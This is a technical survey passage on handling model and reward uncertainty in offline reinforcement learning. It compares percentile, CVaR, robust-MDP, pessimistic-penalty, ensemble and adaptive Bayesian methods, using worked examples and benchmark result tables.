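The linear programme that solves the reward problem does not work here because each model has its own flow constraints, and therefore its own occupancies. These occupancies must all come from the same policy, so each action's share of a state's total occupancy must be equal across models, which is a nonlinear constraint.

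Each transition the agent observes is evidence about which model is right, so a policy that uses past transitions can do better than any policy that uses only the current state.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe Delage and Mannor's approximate solution for Dirichlet priors, which maximises a second-order estimate of the policy's mean return. This estimate takes the return under the average model and corrects it for the curvature in the survival example. The resulting policy falls short of the best quantile by an amount of order 1/√((1 − α)N\*), where N\* is the number of observations of the least-observed state-action pair.

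The estimate does not depend on α, so the method chooses the same policy at every confidence level. Its guarantee relies on the posterior becoming so narrow that the quantile and the mean nearly coincide. If the data hardly cover an action, N\* is close to zero and the guarantee is vacuous, although this is where caution matters most. The estimate is also hard to maximise because it can have several local maxima. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, consider exact optimisation difficult even with independent Dirichlet priors.

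### Uncertainty sets and rectangularity

Most methods replace the quantile with a worst case over a limited set of models, called an uncertainty set or ambiguity set. They search for the policy whose lowest return over that set is highest. If the set contains the true model with posterior probability α, this lowest return is a lower bound on the policy's quantile.

A credible region is a set of this kind built from the posterior. It usually contains every model within a certain distance of the posterior mean. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) use the classical counterpart, a confidence region derived from the observed history.

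Finding the best policy for an arbitrary set of models is again NP-hard. The standard remedy is to assume rectangularity, which means that the transition probabilities of each state-action pair can err independently of all the others. The adversary then picks the worst transition probabilities for each pair separately, and the value v(s) of a state satisfies

v(s) = max over a of min over q in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ q(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

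where U(s, a) is the set of plausible transition probabilities for that pair. This is a Bellman equation, an equation that expresses a state's value through the values of the states that can follow it. One can solve it by starting from any values and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. A weaker version, S-rectangularity, treats the states as independent but allows links between the actions within a state.

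Rectangularity makes the worst case much worse than the posterior implies. Suppose a policy takes 100 steps, and the errors in the predicted rewards are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. A 95% allowance for one step is 1.645, so applying it at every step lowers the predicted total by 164.5. But independent errors partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of 10, and a 95% allowance on the total is only 16.45.

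The sum of 164.5 would be correct if all the errors were the same. This happens when a policy takes the same uncertain action in the same state 100 times, because the model's error about that action repeats at every visit. Rectangularity therefore over-penalizes policies most when they pass through many different state-action pairs.

The usual proof of such a bound requires even larger allowances. To guarantee that all 100 allowances hold together with 95% probability, without using their independence, each must hold with probability 0.9995. The allowance per step is then 3.29, and the total is 329. With 50 states and 5 actions, the same argument requires each of the 250 sets to contain the true transition probabilities with probability 0.9998.

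Several methods try to shrink the uncertainty sets. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that a set can give a valid bound without being a confidence region, and they use the posterior to optimise the set's size and position. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* changes the set's shape by weighting errors about some next states more than others. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a 2012 method that takes the worst of a small number of models, placed around the posterior mean at distances proportional to the posterior's spread.

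### A quantile at every step

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without explicit uncertainty sets. They put the quantile directly into the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of VaR_κ[ Σ_s′ M(s′ | s, a) (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)) ],

where κ is the confidence level used at each step and the quantile is over posterior samples of M. The algorithm starts with all values at zero. For each state and action, it calculates the bracketed quantity under every sampled model and takes the quantile of the results. The value of the state becomes the highest of these quantiles over the actions. Each round shrinks the distance between any two sets of values by at least a factor of γ, so repeating the update leads to a unique solution.

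To guarantee an overall confidence of α with S states, κ has to be 1 − (1 − α)/S. A deterministic policy uses one action per state, so it relies on S quantiles. With this κ, all S quantiles are valid together with posterior probability at least α, and when they are, the policy's true value is at least v(s) in every state. With 50 states and α = 0.95, κ is 0.999, so on average one of 1,000 posterior samples falls in the tail. Song and colleagues use the independence of the state-action pairs to lower κ to α^(1/S), but in this example that is 0.998975, which is barely lower.

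A quantile protects against errors only in the direction that lowers the value of the action under consideration, while a credible region protects against errors in every direction. Lobo, Zick and colleagues show that, with enough data, any credible region extends further than the set implied by the quantile in at least one direction. By their formula, when both use a level of 0.95, the region extends at least 1.9 times as far in that direction with 5 states and at least 5 times as far with 50.

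Their example has a single transition, so rectangularity is irrelevant. The agent moves to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the three probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), the result of updating a uniform prior on nine moves to the first state, nine to the second and none to the third. If p is the probability of the third state, the expected return is 0.25 − 1.25p. The possible summaries at α = 0.80 are as follows.

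| Summary | Value of p | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.048 | 0.190 |
| Lower quantile | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| CVaR | 0.121 | 0.098 |
| Worst case in the credible region | 0.18 | 0.025 |

The paper reports a quantile of 0.17, but direct calculation gives 0.153. An estimate from 100 samples would have a standard error of about 0.012, so sampling error could explain the difference.

The posterior probability that p is at least 0.18 is only 1.9%, so the region meant to give 80% confidence has produced a 98% quantile. Much of the region's size comes from uncertainty about how the other moves divide between the first two states. This division doesn't affect the return, because both rewards are 0.25, but the adversary can use the region's whole radius to raise p.

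### Results on swimming, stock and pests

Lobo, Zick and colleagues tested the method on three problems with known rewards. In Riverswim, which has 5 states, an agent must swim to the far end of a river. The inventory problem has 30 stock levels and 30 order sizes, and the pest control problem has 50 population levels and 5 control measures. The table gives the quantile of return at α = 0.95 on held-out models, with 95% confidence intervals. The two pest control columns differ in the number of posterior samples.

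| Method | Riverswim | Inventory | Pests, small | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at every step | 68.5 ± 5.1 | 458.0 ± 0.7 | −3,102 ± 430 | −4,577 ± 147 |
| The same, assuming a normal posterior | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 452.8 ± 0.0 | −4,006 ± 9 | −4,570 ± 39 |
| Credible region | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 369.7 ± 0.0 | −5,615 ± 80 | −6,013 ± 1,178 |
| Credible region, weighted | 67.9 ± 3.8 | 454.1 ± 4.2 | −5,290 ± 1,084 | −5,408 ± 225 |
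| Baseline for the mean return | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 460.6 ± 0.0 | −3,647 ± 95 | −6,933 ± 154 |
| Hoeffding bound | 51.5 ± 6.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −8,648 ± 60 | −9,127 ± 141 |

The credible regions in the table use the sum of absolute differences as their distance. Regions based on the largest single difference did about as well in Riverswim and much worse elsewhere.

The advantage over credible regions is clear in both pest problems, small in the inventory problem once the region has weights, and absent in Riverswim. The Hoeffding method, which derives its sets from a general concentration inequality, scored zero in the inventory problem, presumably because its policy never ordered any stock.

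The paper includes a baseline called "Soft-Robust", which it describes as maximising the mean return. This baseline had the best lower quantile in the inventory problem, so the cautious method brought no improvement there. At α = 0.70 it also beat the step-wise quantile method in Riverswim and the larger pest problem. The step-wise method only optimises a lower bound on the quantile of the return, and when that bound is loose, a policy chosen for its mean can have a better lower quantile.

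The held-out models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the scores don't test whether the posterior is right.

### One tail or a tail at every step

A static criterion applies the quantile or CVaR once, to the return of the whole policy, while a dynamic criterion applies it again at every step. The two can lead to different decisions even when the posterior has only two hypotheses.

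Suppose the delivery robot's wheels either slip on polished floor or drag on carpet, with equal probability. The first leg of a trip crosses polished floor, where the robot loses an average of 4 minutes against the timetable if its wheels slip and gains 4 otherwise. On the second leg it can choose tile, where it keeps to the timetable, or carpet, where it gains 3 minutes if its wheels are the kind that slip on polished floor and loses 3 if they drag on carpet. Crossing times vary so much that the robot learns almost nothing about its wheels from the first leg. With λ = 0 and α = 0.5, the CVaR is the expected time gained under the worse of the two hypotheses.

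| Plan | Wheels slip on polish | Wheels drag on carpet | Static CVaR | Dynamic CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, then tile | −4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Polish, then carpet | −1 | 1 | −1 | −7 |

Under the static criterion, the robot chooses carpet, because a gain there offsets the loss on polish. But if it applies the same criterion to just the rest of the trip when it reaches the second leg, carpet scores −3 and tile 0. It then switches to tile, and the whole trip has a CVaR of −4, which the plan was meant to avoid. A plan is time-inconsistent if the agent would later abandon it by applying the same criterion again. The robot can prevent the switch by committing to the plan, or by including the first leg's return under each hypothesis when it evaluates the second.

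The dynamic criterion selects tile both at the start and at the second leg, so it is time-consistent. It rejects carpet because it adds the loss from slipping to the loss from dragging, which cannot both occur under either hypothesis. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik explain that a dynamic criterion can be read as assuming that the true model may change at every step.

The Bellman equation makes a criterion consistent because it gives each state a value that does not depend on how the agent got there. Static criteria generally have no such equation, so dynamic programming cannot optimise them.

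### The soft-robust algorithms

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik start from the static version of the soft-robust objective, which takes both the mean and the CVaR over models of the dynamics. Their exact method is a mixed-integer linear programme with separate occupancies for each model and a 0-or-1 variable for each state-action pair. An action can have a positive occupancy only if its variable is 1, so all the models must share one deterministic policy. With 51 states, 5 actions and 100 models, the programme has 25,500 occupancies and 255 of these variables, and such programmes do not scale well.

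Their second method, soft-robust value iteration (SRVI), approximates the objective so that a Bellman equation applies. The static objective equals the lowest mean return that an adversary can produce by reweighting the models within the limits set by α and λ. SRVI instead blends the reweighted models into one model before calculating the return, and it lets the adversary choose new weights in every state.

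Blending causes the error in the survival example, where the average model gave 5.26 instead of 6.79. The error can also make a policy look too good. If each working day brought a reward of −1 instead of 1, blending would give −5.26 when the true mean is −6.79. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik show that the error is small when a policy visits the same states about equally often under all the models.

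The freedom to choose new weights in each state does no harm if the models rank in the same order, from best to worst, in every state. A single unknown, such as overall wheel grip, might produce such a ranking. In the polish and carpet example, the ranking reverses between the two legs, so this freedom makes the plan look worse than it is.

The static form also removes the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the policy with the highest estimated return to have an estimate that is too high. The paper proves that a policy chosen for its posterior mean return earns exactly that return on average, and that adding caution can only make the estimate too low on average. The proof assumes that the true model is a draw from the prior. In a test with 5 states, 3 actions and 100 recorded transitions, agents that planned with the empirical transition frequencies consistently earned less than they had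 estimated. A dynamic criterion reduced this shortfall slightly, and the static one eliminated it.

In a pest control test with 300 recorded transitions, the policy for the average model had the highest mean return but a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. The policy based on a credible region was safer but had a lower mean return, and it did not address the heaviest losses. At α = 0.7, the soft-robust methods gave better combinations of mean return and tail risk than the earlier methods.

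The second test used a simulator of tumour growth, where the agent decides every month whether to give chemotherapy. More weight on CVaR improved results in the tail under the 100 models used for training, as expected. The pattern did not fully hold under 50 fresh models, which the paper attributes to generalisation error. With α = 0.9, only five of the fresh models were in the tail, so the test was also noisy.

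### How caution fades as data accumulate

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how pessimistic a dynamic criterion is. Their Bellman equation takes the CVaR over the posterior at each step. When the posterior is narrow, each step lowers the estimated value by an average of about

γ · k_α · SD / √n,

where SD is the standard deviation of the next state's value, n is the number of observations of that state-action pair, and k_α is 2.06 at α = 0.95. For the step-wise quantile of Song and colleagues, the multiplier is 1.64.

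With γ = 0.9, an SD of 10 and 100 observations of every pair, each step lowers the value by 1.86. The discounted number of steps is 10, so the total reduction is about 18.6. With 10,000 observations of each pair, the total reduction would be 1.86. If the policy divides its time evenly between ten states whose errors are independent, a single CVaR over the whole return would lower the value by only 5.9 with 100 observations. The two criteria agree when the policy spends all its time in one state.

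Both papers use this shrinking penalty for agents that keep collecting data. Song and colleagues start with a low quantile and later raise it for actions with few observations, which turns the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus for exploring. The bonus doesn't help an offline agent, which can't collect the missing data.

Wang and colleagues, whose policy-gradient method applies the tail risk measure once, over the posterior, tested how well cautious policies perform under the true dynamics. They used Frozen Lake, a benchmark in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. The table gives the average cost over 50 data sets, with standard errors. Lower costs are better, and the best possible cost is 32.50.

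| Method | 5 data points | 50 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood model | 37.06 ± 0.93 | 33.34 ± 0.09 |
| Worst case, best of three set sizes | 35.22 ± 0.73 | 32.86 ± 0.06 |
| Posterior mean | 33.89 ± 0.35 | 32.78 ± 0.01 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 33.10 ± 0.13 | 32.76 ± 0.01 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 32.85 ± 0.06 | 32.74 ± 0.00 |

With 5 data points, replacing the maximum-likelihood model with the posterior mean saved 3.17, and moving from the mean to CVaR at α = 0.9 saved another 1.03. With 50 data points, the savings were 0.56 and 0.04. Most of the benefit therefore came from using a posterior instead of a point estimate. The more cautious CVaR objective also helped when data were very scarce, and unlike in the QVIRL gridworlds, it improved the average result under the true model.

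A risk-neutral agent maximises the posterior mean return, which *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) presents as the main alternative to planning for a near-worst case.

### When the reward is unknown too

Imitation from a fixed data set combines both problems. The agent has to infer the reward from the demonstrator's choices and the dynamics from what followed them. The joint posterior over a reward function R and a model M is

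P(R, M | D) ∝ P(R) · P(M) · Π_t P(a_t | s_t, R, M) · M(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The third factor is the softmax model of the demonstrator. Its action values Q\* depend on both R and M, so this factor links the two even if their priors are independent.

Suppose the delivery robot's trainer can use a ramp that gains 2 units of reward over the ordinary route. The wheels slip on the ramp with probability 0.1 or 0.5, and a slip reduces the reward by 1 or 10. All four combinations are equally likely at first. The ramp's net value is positive in three of them and −3 in the fourth, where slips are frequent and the loss from each is large. The trainer, with β = 1, takes the ramp once and doesn't slip.

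The posterior probability that slips are frequent is now 23%, and the probability that they are severe is 36%. Multiplying these gives an 8.4% probability that slips are both, but under the joint posterior it is 1.3%. Neither frequent slips nor severe slips alone would have deterred the trainer, but the combination probably would have. At α = 0.90, the ramp's CVaR is 0.49 under the joint posterior, so a fully cautious robot takes the ramp. If the robot instead treats frequency and severity as independent, the CVaR is −2.36 and it avoids the ramp.

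If the trainer wrongly believes that slips are rare, the demonstration gives false reassurance about the combination.

The methods for uncertain dynamics need little change to use a joint posterior over rewards and transitions. Wang and Zhou define their Bellman equation for parameters that determine both, and *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) optimises a quantile when costs and transition probabilities are both uncertain. Each sampled hypothesis is a pair (R_i, M_i), and the tail consists of the pairs under which the policy does worst. Obtaining the samples is the difficult part. A walk like PolicyWalk has to solve a new planning problem whenever the reward or the transition model changes. ValueWalk uses the transition probabilities to convert action values to rewards, so it would have to sample those probabilities as well.

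Conservative methods for offline IRL generally avoid the joint posterior. They fit a dynamics model, estimate where limited data make it unreliable, and lower the learned reward or value there. This keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but the penalty depends on how well the data cover an action, not on how much the action might reduce the reward. Two equally unfamiliar ramps would receive about the same penalty, even if a slip reduces the reward by 1 on one ramp and might reduce it by 10 on the other.

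A simpler option is to imitate without inferring a reward. Wang and colleagues tried this on Frozen Lake by minimising the CVaR, over the posterior for the dynamics, of the mismatch between the states the policy visits and those an expert visits. Their policies matched the expert more closely, and more consistently across data sets, than policies based on the maximum-likelihood model. The agent needs the expert's distribution over states as its target, and without a reward function it cannot identify which departures from that distribution would be harmful.

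## Other ways offline reinforcement learning handles uncertainty, compared

Most offline RL algorithms estimate the value of each action and lower the estimate where the data are thin, without computing a posterior over models of the environment. They need to lower it because the Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions. Suppose a state has 20 equally good actions, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 20 estimates is then too high by 1.87 on average. The update passes this error back to the preceding state, where another maximum adds to it, and with γ = 0.9 the total overestimate approaches 18.7. An offline agent can't correct these estimates by trying the overrated actions, as an agent that collects new data would.

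### Subtracting a penalty at every step

Pessimistic value iteration, which Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) introduced in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtracts a penalty Γ from every estimate. For a task of H steps, it works backwards from the last step and computes

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Γ(s, a), with V(s) = max_a Q(s, a),

where r̂ and P̂ are estimates of the reward and the transition probabilities. Agents that explore often add such a term as a bonus, and here it has the opposite sign. Γ has to be at least as large as the estimation error for all state-action pairs at once, with probability 1 − ξ. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same condition.

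A simple penalty is proportional to H/√n, where n is the number of times the data contain a given action in a given state. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this overly pessimistic and replaces H with the standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next state's value. With H = 100, n = 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the penalty falls from 10 to 0.5, ignoring constants. If the posterior is roughly normal, the smaller penalty is a multiple of the posterior standard deviation, so subtracting it amounts to taking a lower quantile at each step.

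The guarantee follows in two steps. If every penalty is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy is never above its true value. For any other policy π, the estimate falls short of the true return by at most 2Γ per step, once for the estimation error and once for the penalty. The learned policy has the highest estimate, so

ρ(π) − ρ(learned policy) ≤ 2 · E_π[Σ_h Γ(s_h, a_h)].

The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose path the data cover well, even if the data have gaps elsewhere.

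Poor coverage of the best policy increases the amount of data needed. The main term of the 2025 review's bound contains how often the optimal policy takes an action, divided by the square root of that action's frequency in the data. Suppose the optimal policy takes an action half the time. If the action makes up 0.5% of the data instead of 50%, its contribution to the bound is ten times larger, and offsetting that takes 100 times as many transitions. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, summarises coverage in a single coefficient, which is infinite if the target policy relies on something the data never contain. Without further assumptions, no amount of data then guarantees that the learned policy will approach the optimum. Steier advises practitioners to estimate coverage first and to withhold the policy if coverage is poor.

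### Staying near the recorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counts nothing. In the form that *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives, it fits the value function by minimising

c · (E_{a∼π}[Q(s, a)] − E_{a∼π_D}[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_{a∼π_D}[(Q(s, a) − target)²],

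averaged over the recorded states. Here π is usually the current policy, π_D is the policy that produced the data, the target is the usual reward plus discounted next value, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If the values are separate entries in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − c · (π(a | s)/π_D(a | s) − 1).

Suppose 10% of recorded trips take a shortcut and 90% a detour, and the current policy always takes the shortcut. CQL lowers the shortcut's value by 9c and raises the detour's by c, so individual values can be too high. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound only for the average value over the policy's own actions, and only if c is large enough.

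*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this average penalty is c times the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies. The divergence measures how far the policy departs from the data and contains no information about uncertainty. A data set with 10 shortcuts in 100 trips and one with 100,000 in a million trips both produce a penalty of 9c, although the posterior standard deviation of the shortcut's value would be about 100 times smaller with the larger data set. CQL therefore cannot be translated into a quantile or a CVaR.

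The 2021 paper also reports tests on two simulated robots with mixtures of expert and random data, in which CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. The formula predicts this, because adding random data makes the expert's actions rarer and so raises the penalty on them. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) concede in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that shares three authors with the CQL paper, that the method tends to underestimate values too much.

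Other methods leave unrecorded actions out of the maximum. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* proves that this is equivalent to a maxmin criterion in which an adversary chooses the reward for every unrecorded action and every step after it. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, every unrecorded action has a value of −10. As in maxmin imitation learning, the probability of such low rewards doesn't affect this value.

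### Penalties from an ensemble of models

Two methods from 2020, MOReL by Kidambi and colleagues and MOPO by Yu and colleagues, measure uncertainty with an ensemble. Both train several networks to predict the next state and the reward, then train the policy on trajectories that the networks generate. When the networks disagree by more than a threshold, MOReL ends the trajectory with a large penalty. MOPO lets it continue but subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

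Q(s, a) ← r̂ − c · U(s, a) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′),

where U measures uncertainty. MOReL can use trajectories of up to 500 steps, while MOPO usually stops after one to five.

U usually describes the prediction of the next state, so c has to convert an error in position or speed into an error in return as well as set the quantile. Setting c to 1.645 therefore doesn't generally give a 95% quantile. MOPO's original U is also aleatoric, meaning it reflects randomness in the environment rather than a lack of data. If a wheel slips half the time, the penalty would be about the same after a million observations as after a hundred.

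According to the long-horizon paper, researchers commonly choose such settings in offline RL benchmarks by running the finished policies in the true environment. The chosen c then compensates for a poorly calibrated U, the conversion between units and the difficulty of the task, so it cannot be read as a confidence level.

A penalty proportional to the variance has a clearer meaning. For a normal distribution, the entropic risk measure with parameter η equals the mean minus η/2 times the variance. The long-horizon paper derives such a penalty from an adversary who may change the dynamics but incurs a KL-divergence penalty for doing so. The variance in that derivation comes from randomness in the true environment. An ensemble's variance can also include disagreement between models, so the derivation justifies the form of the penalty better than its size.

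### The minimum over several value estimates

A simpler approach trains several value functions and uses the lowest in the update target r + γ min_j Q_j(s′, a′). An alternative subtracts c standard deviations from their mean. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) prefer the minimum because the number of value functions is then the only setting that controls pessimism. Their value functions share one set of weights, with small individual adjustments, so they need little more computation than a single network.

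The table shows how many standard deviations below the mean the expected minimum lies if the estimates are independent draws from a normal posterior. The corresponding values given earlier were 1.645 for the 95% quantile and 2.06 for the CVaR.

| Number of estimates | Standard deviations below the mean | Matching quantile level α | Matching CVaR level α | Standard deviations below the mean, correlation 0.9 |
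|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The last column shows why independence matters. Networks with the same architecture trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and taking the minimum of their estimates cannot correct a mistake they share. If their estimates had a correlation of 0.9, it would take about a million networks to make the minimum as conservative as that of ten independent estimates. The EDAC method counters this by training its value functions to differ in how their outputs change with the action.

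Even with independent estimates, the table applies to only one update. Like other dynamic criteria, taking the minimum at every update does not give the same quantile of the whole return.

### Maximising the mean with a policy that adapts

All these methods learn a fixed policy, which does not adapt to what the agent observes after deployment. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that the agent should instead maximise the mean return over the posterior, with a policy that can depend on everything it has observed since the start of the episode. They treat the agent's environment as an unknown draw from the posterior and call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process).

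In their example, an agent has to leave a room with four doors. A picture shows which door is unlocked, but the agent can misread it. Suppose the agent gives one door a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. A policy that always tries the most likely door stays stuck forever 30% of the time. The best fixed random policy needs 3.2 attempts on average, while an agent that remembers which doors were locked needs an average of 1.6. Making a fixed policy more pessimistic would not help, because it would still repeat its mistakes.

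They prove that the best adaptive policy can far outperform the best fixed one. The adaptive policy needs only the current state and the change in each hypothesis's probability since deployment. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit the recommendation to policies that will keep adapting through interaction. They warn that if offline training gives an action almost no probability, the action can be hard to recover later, even if it turns out to be good. They also hold that an adaptive policy can remain risk-averse.

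The usual reply is that trying uncertain actions is unacceptable where a single mistake could do serious harm. Maximising the mean discourages such actions only to the extent that they lower the expected return. In driving or medicine, someone who accepts the posterior may still reject maximising its mean as the objective.

### Long trajectories without a penalty

Ghosh and colleagues' practical algorithm was still pessimistic, because it trained its value functions on the minimum over an ensemble. The long-horizon paper's method, NEUBAY, drops the uncertainty penalty. In the paper's introductory example, an agent chooses between two arms 100 times. The recorded data contain only arm 0, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. The ensemble's predictions varied about ten times as much for arm 1, so an agent with a large enough penalty always chose arm 0. Without the penalty, the agent tried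 arm 1 briefly and then settled on the better arm. Always choosing arm 0 yields 50 points on average. If the agent instead tries arm 1 ten times and then correctly picks the better arm, it averages 3 points less when arm 1 gives a reward 20% of the time and 30 points more when arm 1 does so 80% of the time.

For larger tasks, NEUBAY trains 100 networks to predict the next state and reward. It draws one network for each simulated trajectory and uses it throughout, so the policy can learn to identify which environment it is in. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. NEUBAY stops a trajectory early when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

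Long trajectories replace the penalty as the way to limit overestimation. An action's value is the sum of H predicted rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value of the state reached, and most of the overestimation comes from that last estimate. With γ = 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 200. However, prediction errors can build up over a long trajectory. NEUBAY controls them by normalising the networks' internal features, which keeps the predicted states from growing without limit.

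In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the trajectories ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Lowering the stopping threshold from the maximum recorded disagreement to the 90th percentile cut the average score on 12 locomotion data sets from 80.1 to 22.5.

D4RL and NeoRL are benchmarks with recorded data from simulated robots. In D4RL, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best conservative method that also learns a model.

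| Benchmark | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit, object manipulation | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze, navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY trails on all four averages, by a wide margin in AntMaze, but it has the best mean score so far on 7 of the 33 data sets, and 3 of those gains are statistically significant. Its results varied greatly with the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 data sets with medium quality and moderate coverage, 5 of the 11 with low quality, and only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

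Adding a small penalty hardly changed the locomotion average, and the largest penalty lowered it to 57.4. But on one hopping-robot data set, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty strength differed among the data sets that gained most, which supports the view that the right c depends on the task.

The evidence that adaptation itself helps is mixed. Removing the policy's memory lowered the D4RL locomotion average from 80.1 to 75.8, but raised the NeoRL average from 64.7 to 66.8. In the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without memory. The researchers also used the true environment to tune two settings for each data set, as they say their competitors do. They suggest testing policies under the learned posterior instead, which users could do without access to the environment.

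### Two posterior methods from 2026

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces PhyB, which keeps the pessimism. For each update, PhyB draws N = 10 dynamics models, keeps the k = 5 that predict the lowest next value, and averages them with weights proportional to exp(−q/0.33), where q is the predicted value. The selection resembles Chen and Bowling's k-of-N criterion, except that PhyB repeats it at every step. The weights have the same form as those of the entropic risk measure, so they depend on the scale of the rewards. If one model's predicted value is 1 lower than another's, it gets about 20 times as much weight.

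If the estimates were independent and normal, PhyB would lower each value by between 0.74 and 1.54 standard deviations, depending on how unequal the weights are. Less caution worked better in its test on three data sets that mix medium and expert data. Drawing five models and keeping all five gave the highest scores, from 113.9 to 119.9, compared with 106.4 to 112.6 for keeping five of twelve. PhyB's lower bound on the true return assumes that the true dynamics are among the sampled models.

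PhyB was also tested on a currency-trading task with a random exchange rate. Its score of 101.6 ± 3.7 was within the noise of the 100.4 ± 3.6 scored by TD3+BC, a simple method that adds imitation of the recorded actions to ordinary RL.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PSPO, which has no uncertainty penalty. PSPO weights ten models by how well their predictions agree with the current value function, draws from them to generate transitions, and penalises the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. It averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL data sets and was the best of eight methods on 13 of them. PhyB averaged 91.0 on the same data sets. Against PMDB, the strongest competitor, Lin, Zhang and colleagues report t = 2.019 and p ≈ 0.029. That p-value is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.06.

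PSPO gives a model more weight when it agrees with the value function, even if the value function is wrong. The recorded transitions affect the weights only through the models' initial training, so the weights are not a posterior in the usual sense. At the paper's recommended setting, the weights on the three running-robot data sets it examined were so unequal that the ensemble was effectively 1.3 to 2 models, which leaves no usable 5% tail. PSPO's penalty for departing from recorded behaviour is also a form of conservatism, and removing it lowered scores by 5% to 79%.

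The table compares methods on the 12 D4RL locomotion data sets that the NEUBAY, PhyB and PSPO papers all used.

| Method | How it handles uncertainty | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | Penalises departure from recorded actions | 61.6 |
| MOReL | Ends trajectories where models disagree | 64.3 |
| MOPO | Subtracts an uncertainty penalty from rewards | 70.3 |
| EDAC | Minimum over varied value functions | 76.0 |
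| PMDB | Favours models near a low quantile | 79.9 |
| NEUBAY | Posterior mean with an adaptive policy | 80.1 |
| PhyB | Weighted average of the worst 5 of 10 models | 81.7 |
| VIPO | Penalises inconsistent value estimates | 83.6 |
| PSPO | Reweighted models, stays near recorded behaviour | 84.0 |

CQL, MOReL and MOPO now serve mainly as baselines. Among the five highest scores, how a method handles uncertainty does not predict its rank. Non-Bayesian methods can also use long trajectories. ADM-v2, another 2026 method, generates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and combines them with an uncertainty penalty.

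### The reward posterior beside them

BROIL and its policy-gradient version differ from both schools of offline RL in what is uncertain and in what they can learn later.

| | Reward posterior | Pessimistic offline RL | Adaptive Bayesian offline RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | The reward | The dynamics, and the reward for rarely recorded actions | The dynamics, and the reward for rarely recorded actions |
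| What the agent observes after deployment | States, usually without rewards | States and often rewards, which a fixed policy ignores | States and often rewards, which change later choices |
| Where the tail is | In the return of the whole policy | Usually in the estimate at each step | Nowhere, because the objective is the mean |
| Data | Demonstrations or preferences, plus known dynamics or a simulator | Transitions with rewards that cover a good policy | Transitions with rewards, and a posterior that includes the true environment |
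| Guarantee | A return at or above the quantile, with posterior probability α | A loss of at most twice the summed penalties on the best policy's path, with probability 1 − ξ | The highest mean return over the posterior |

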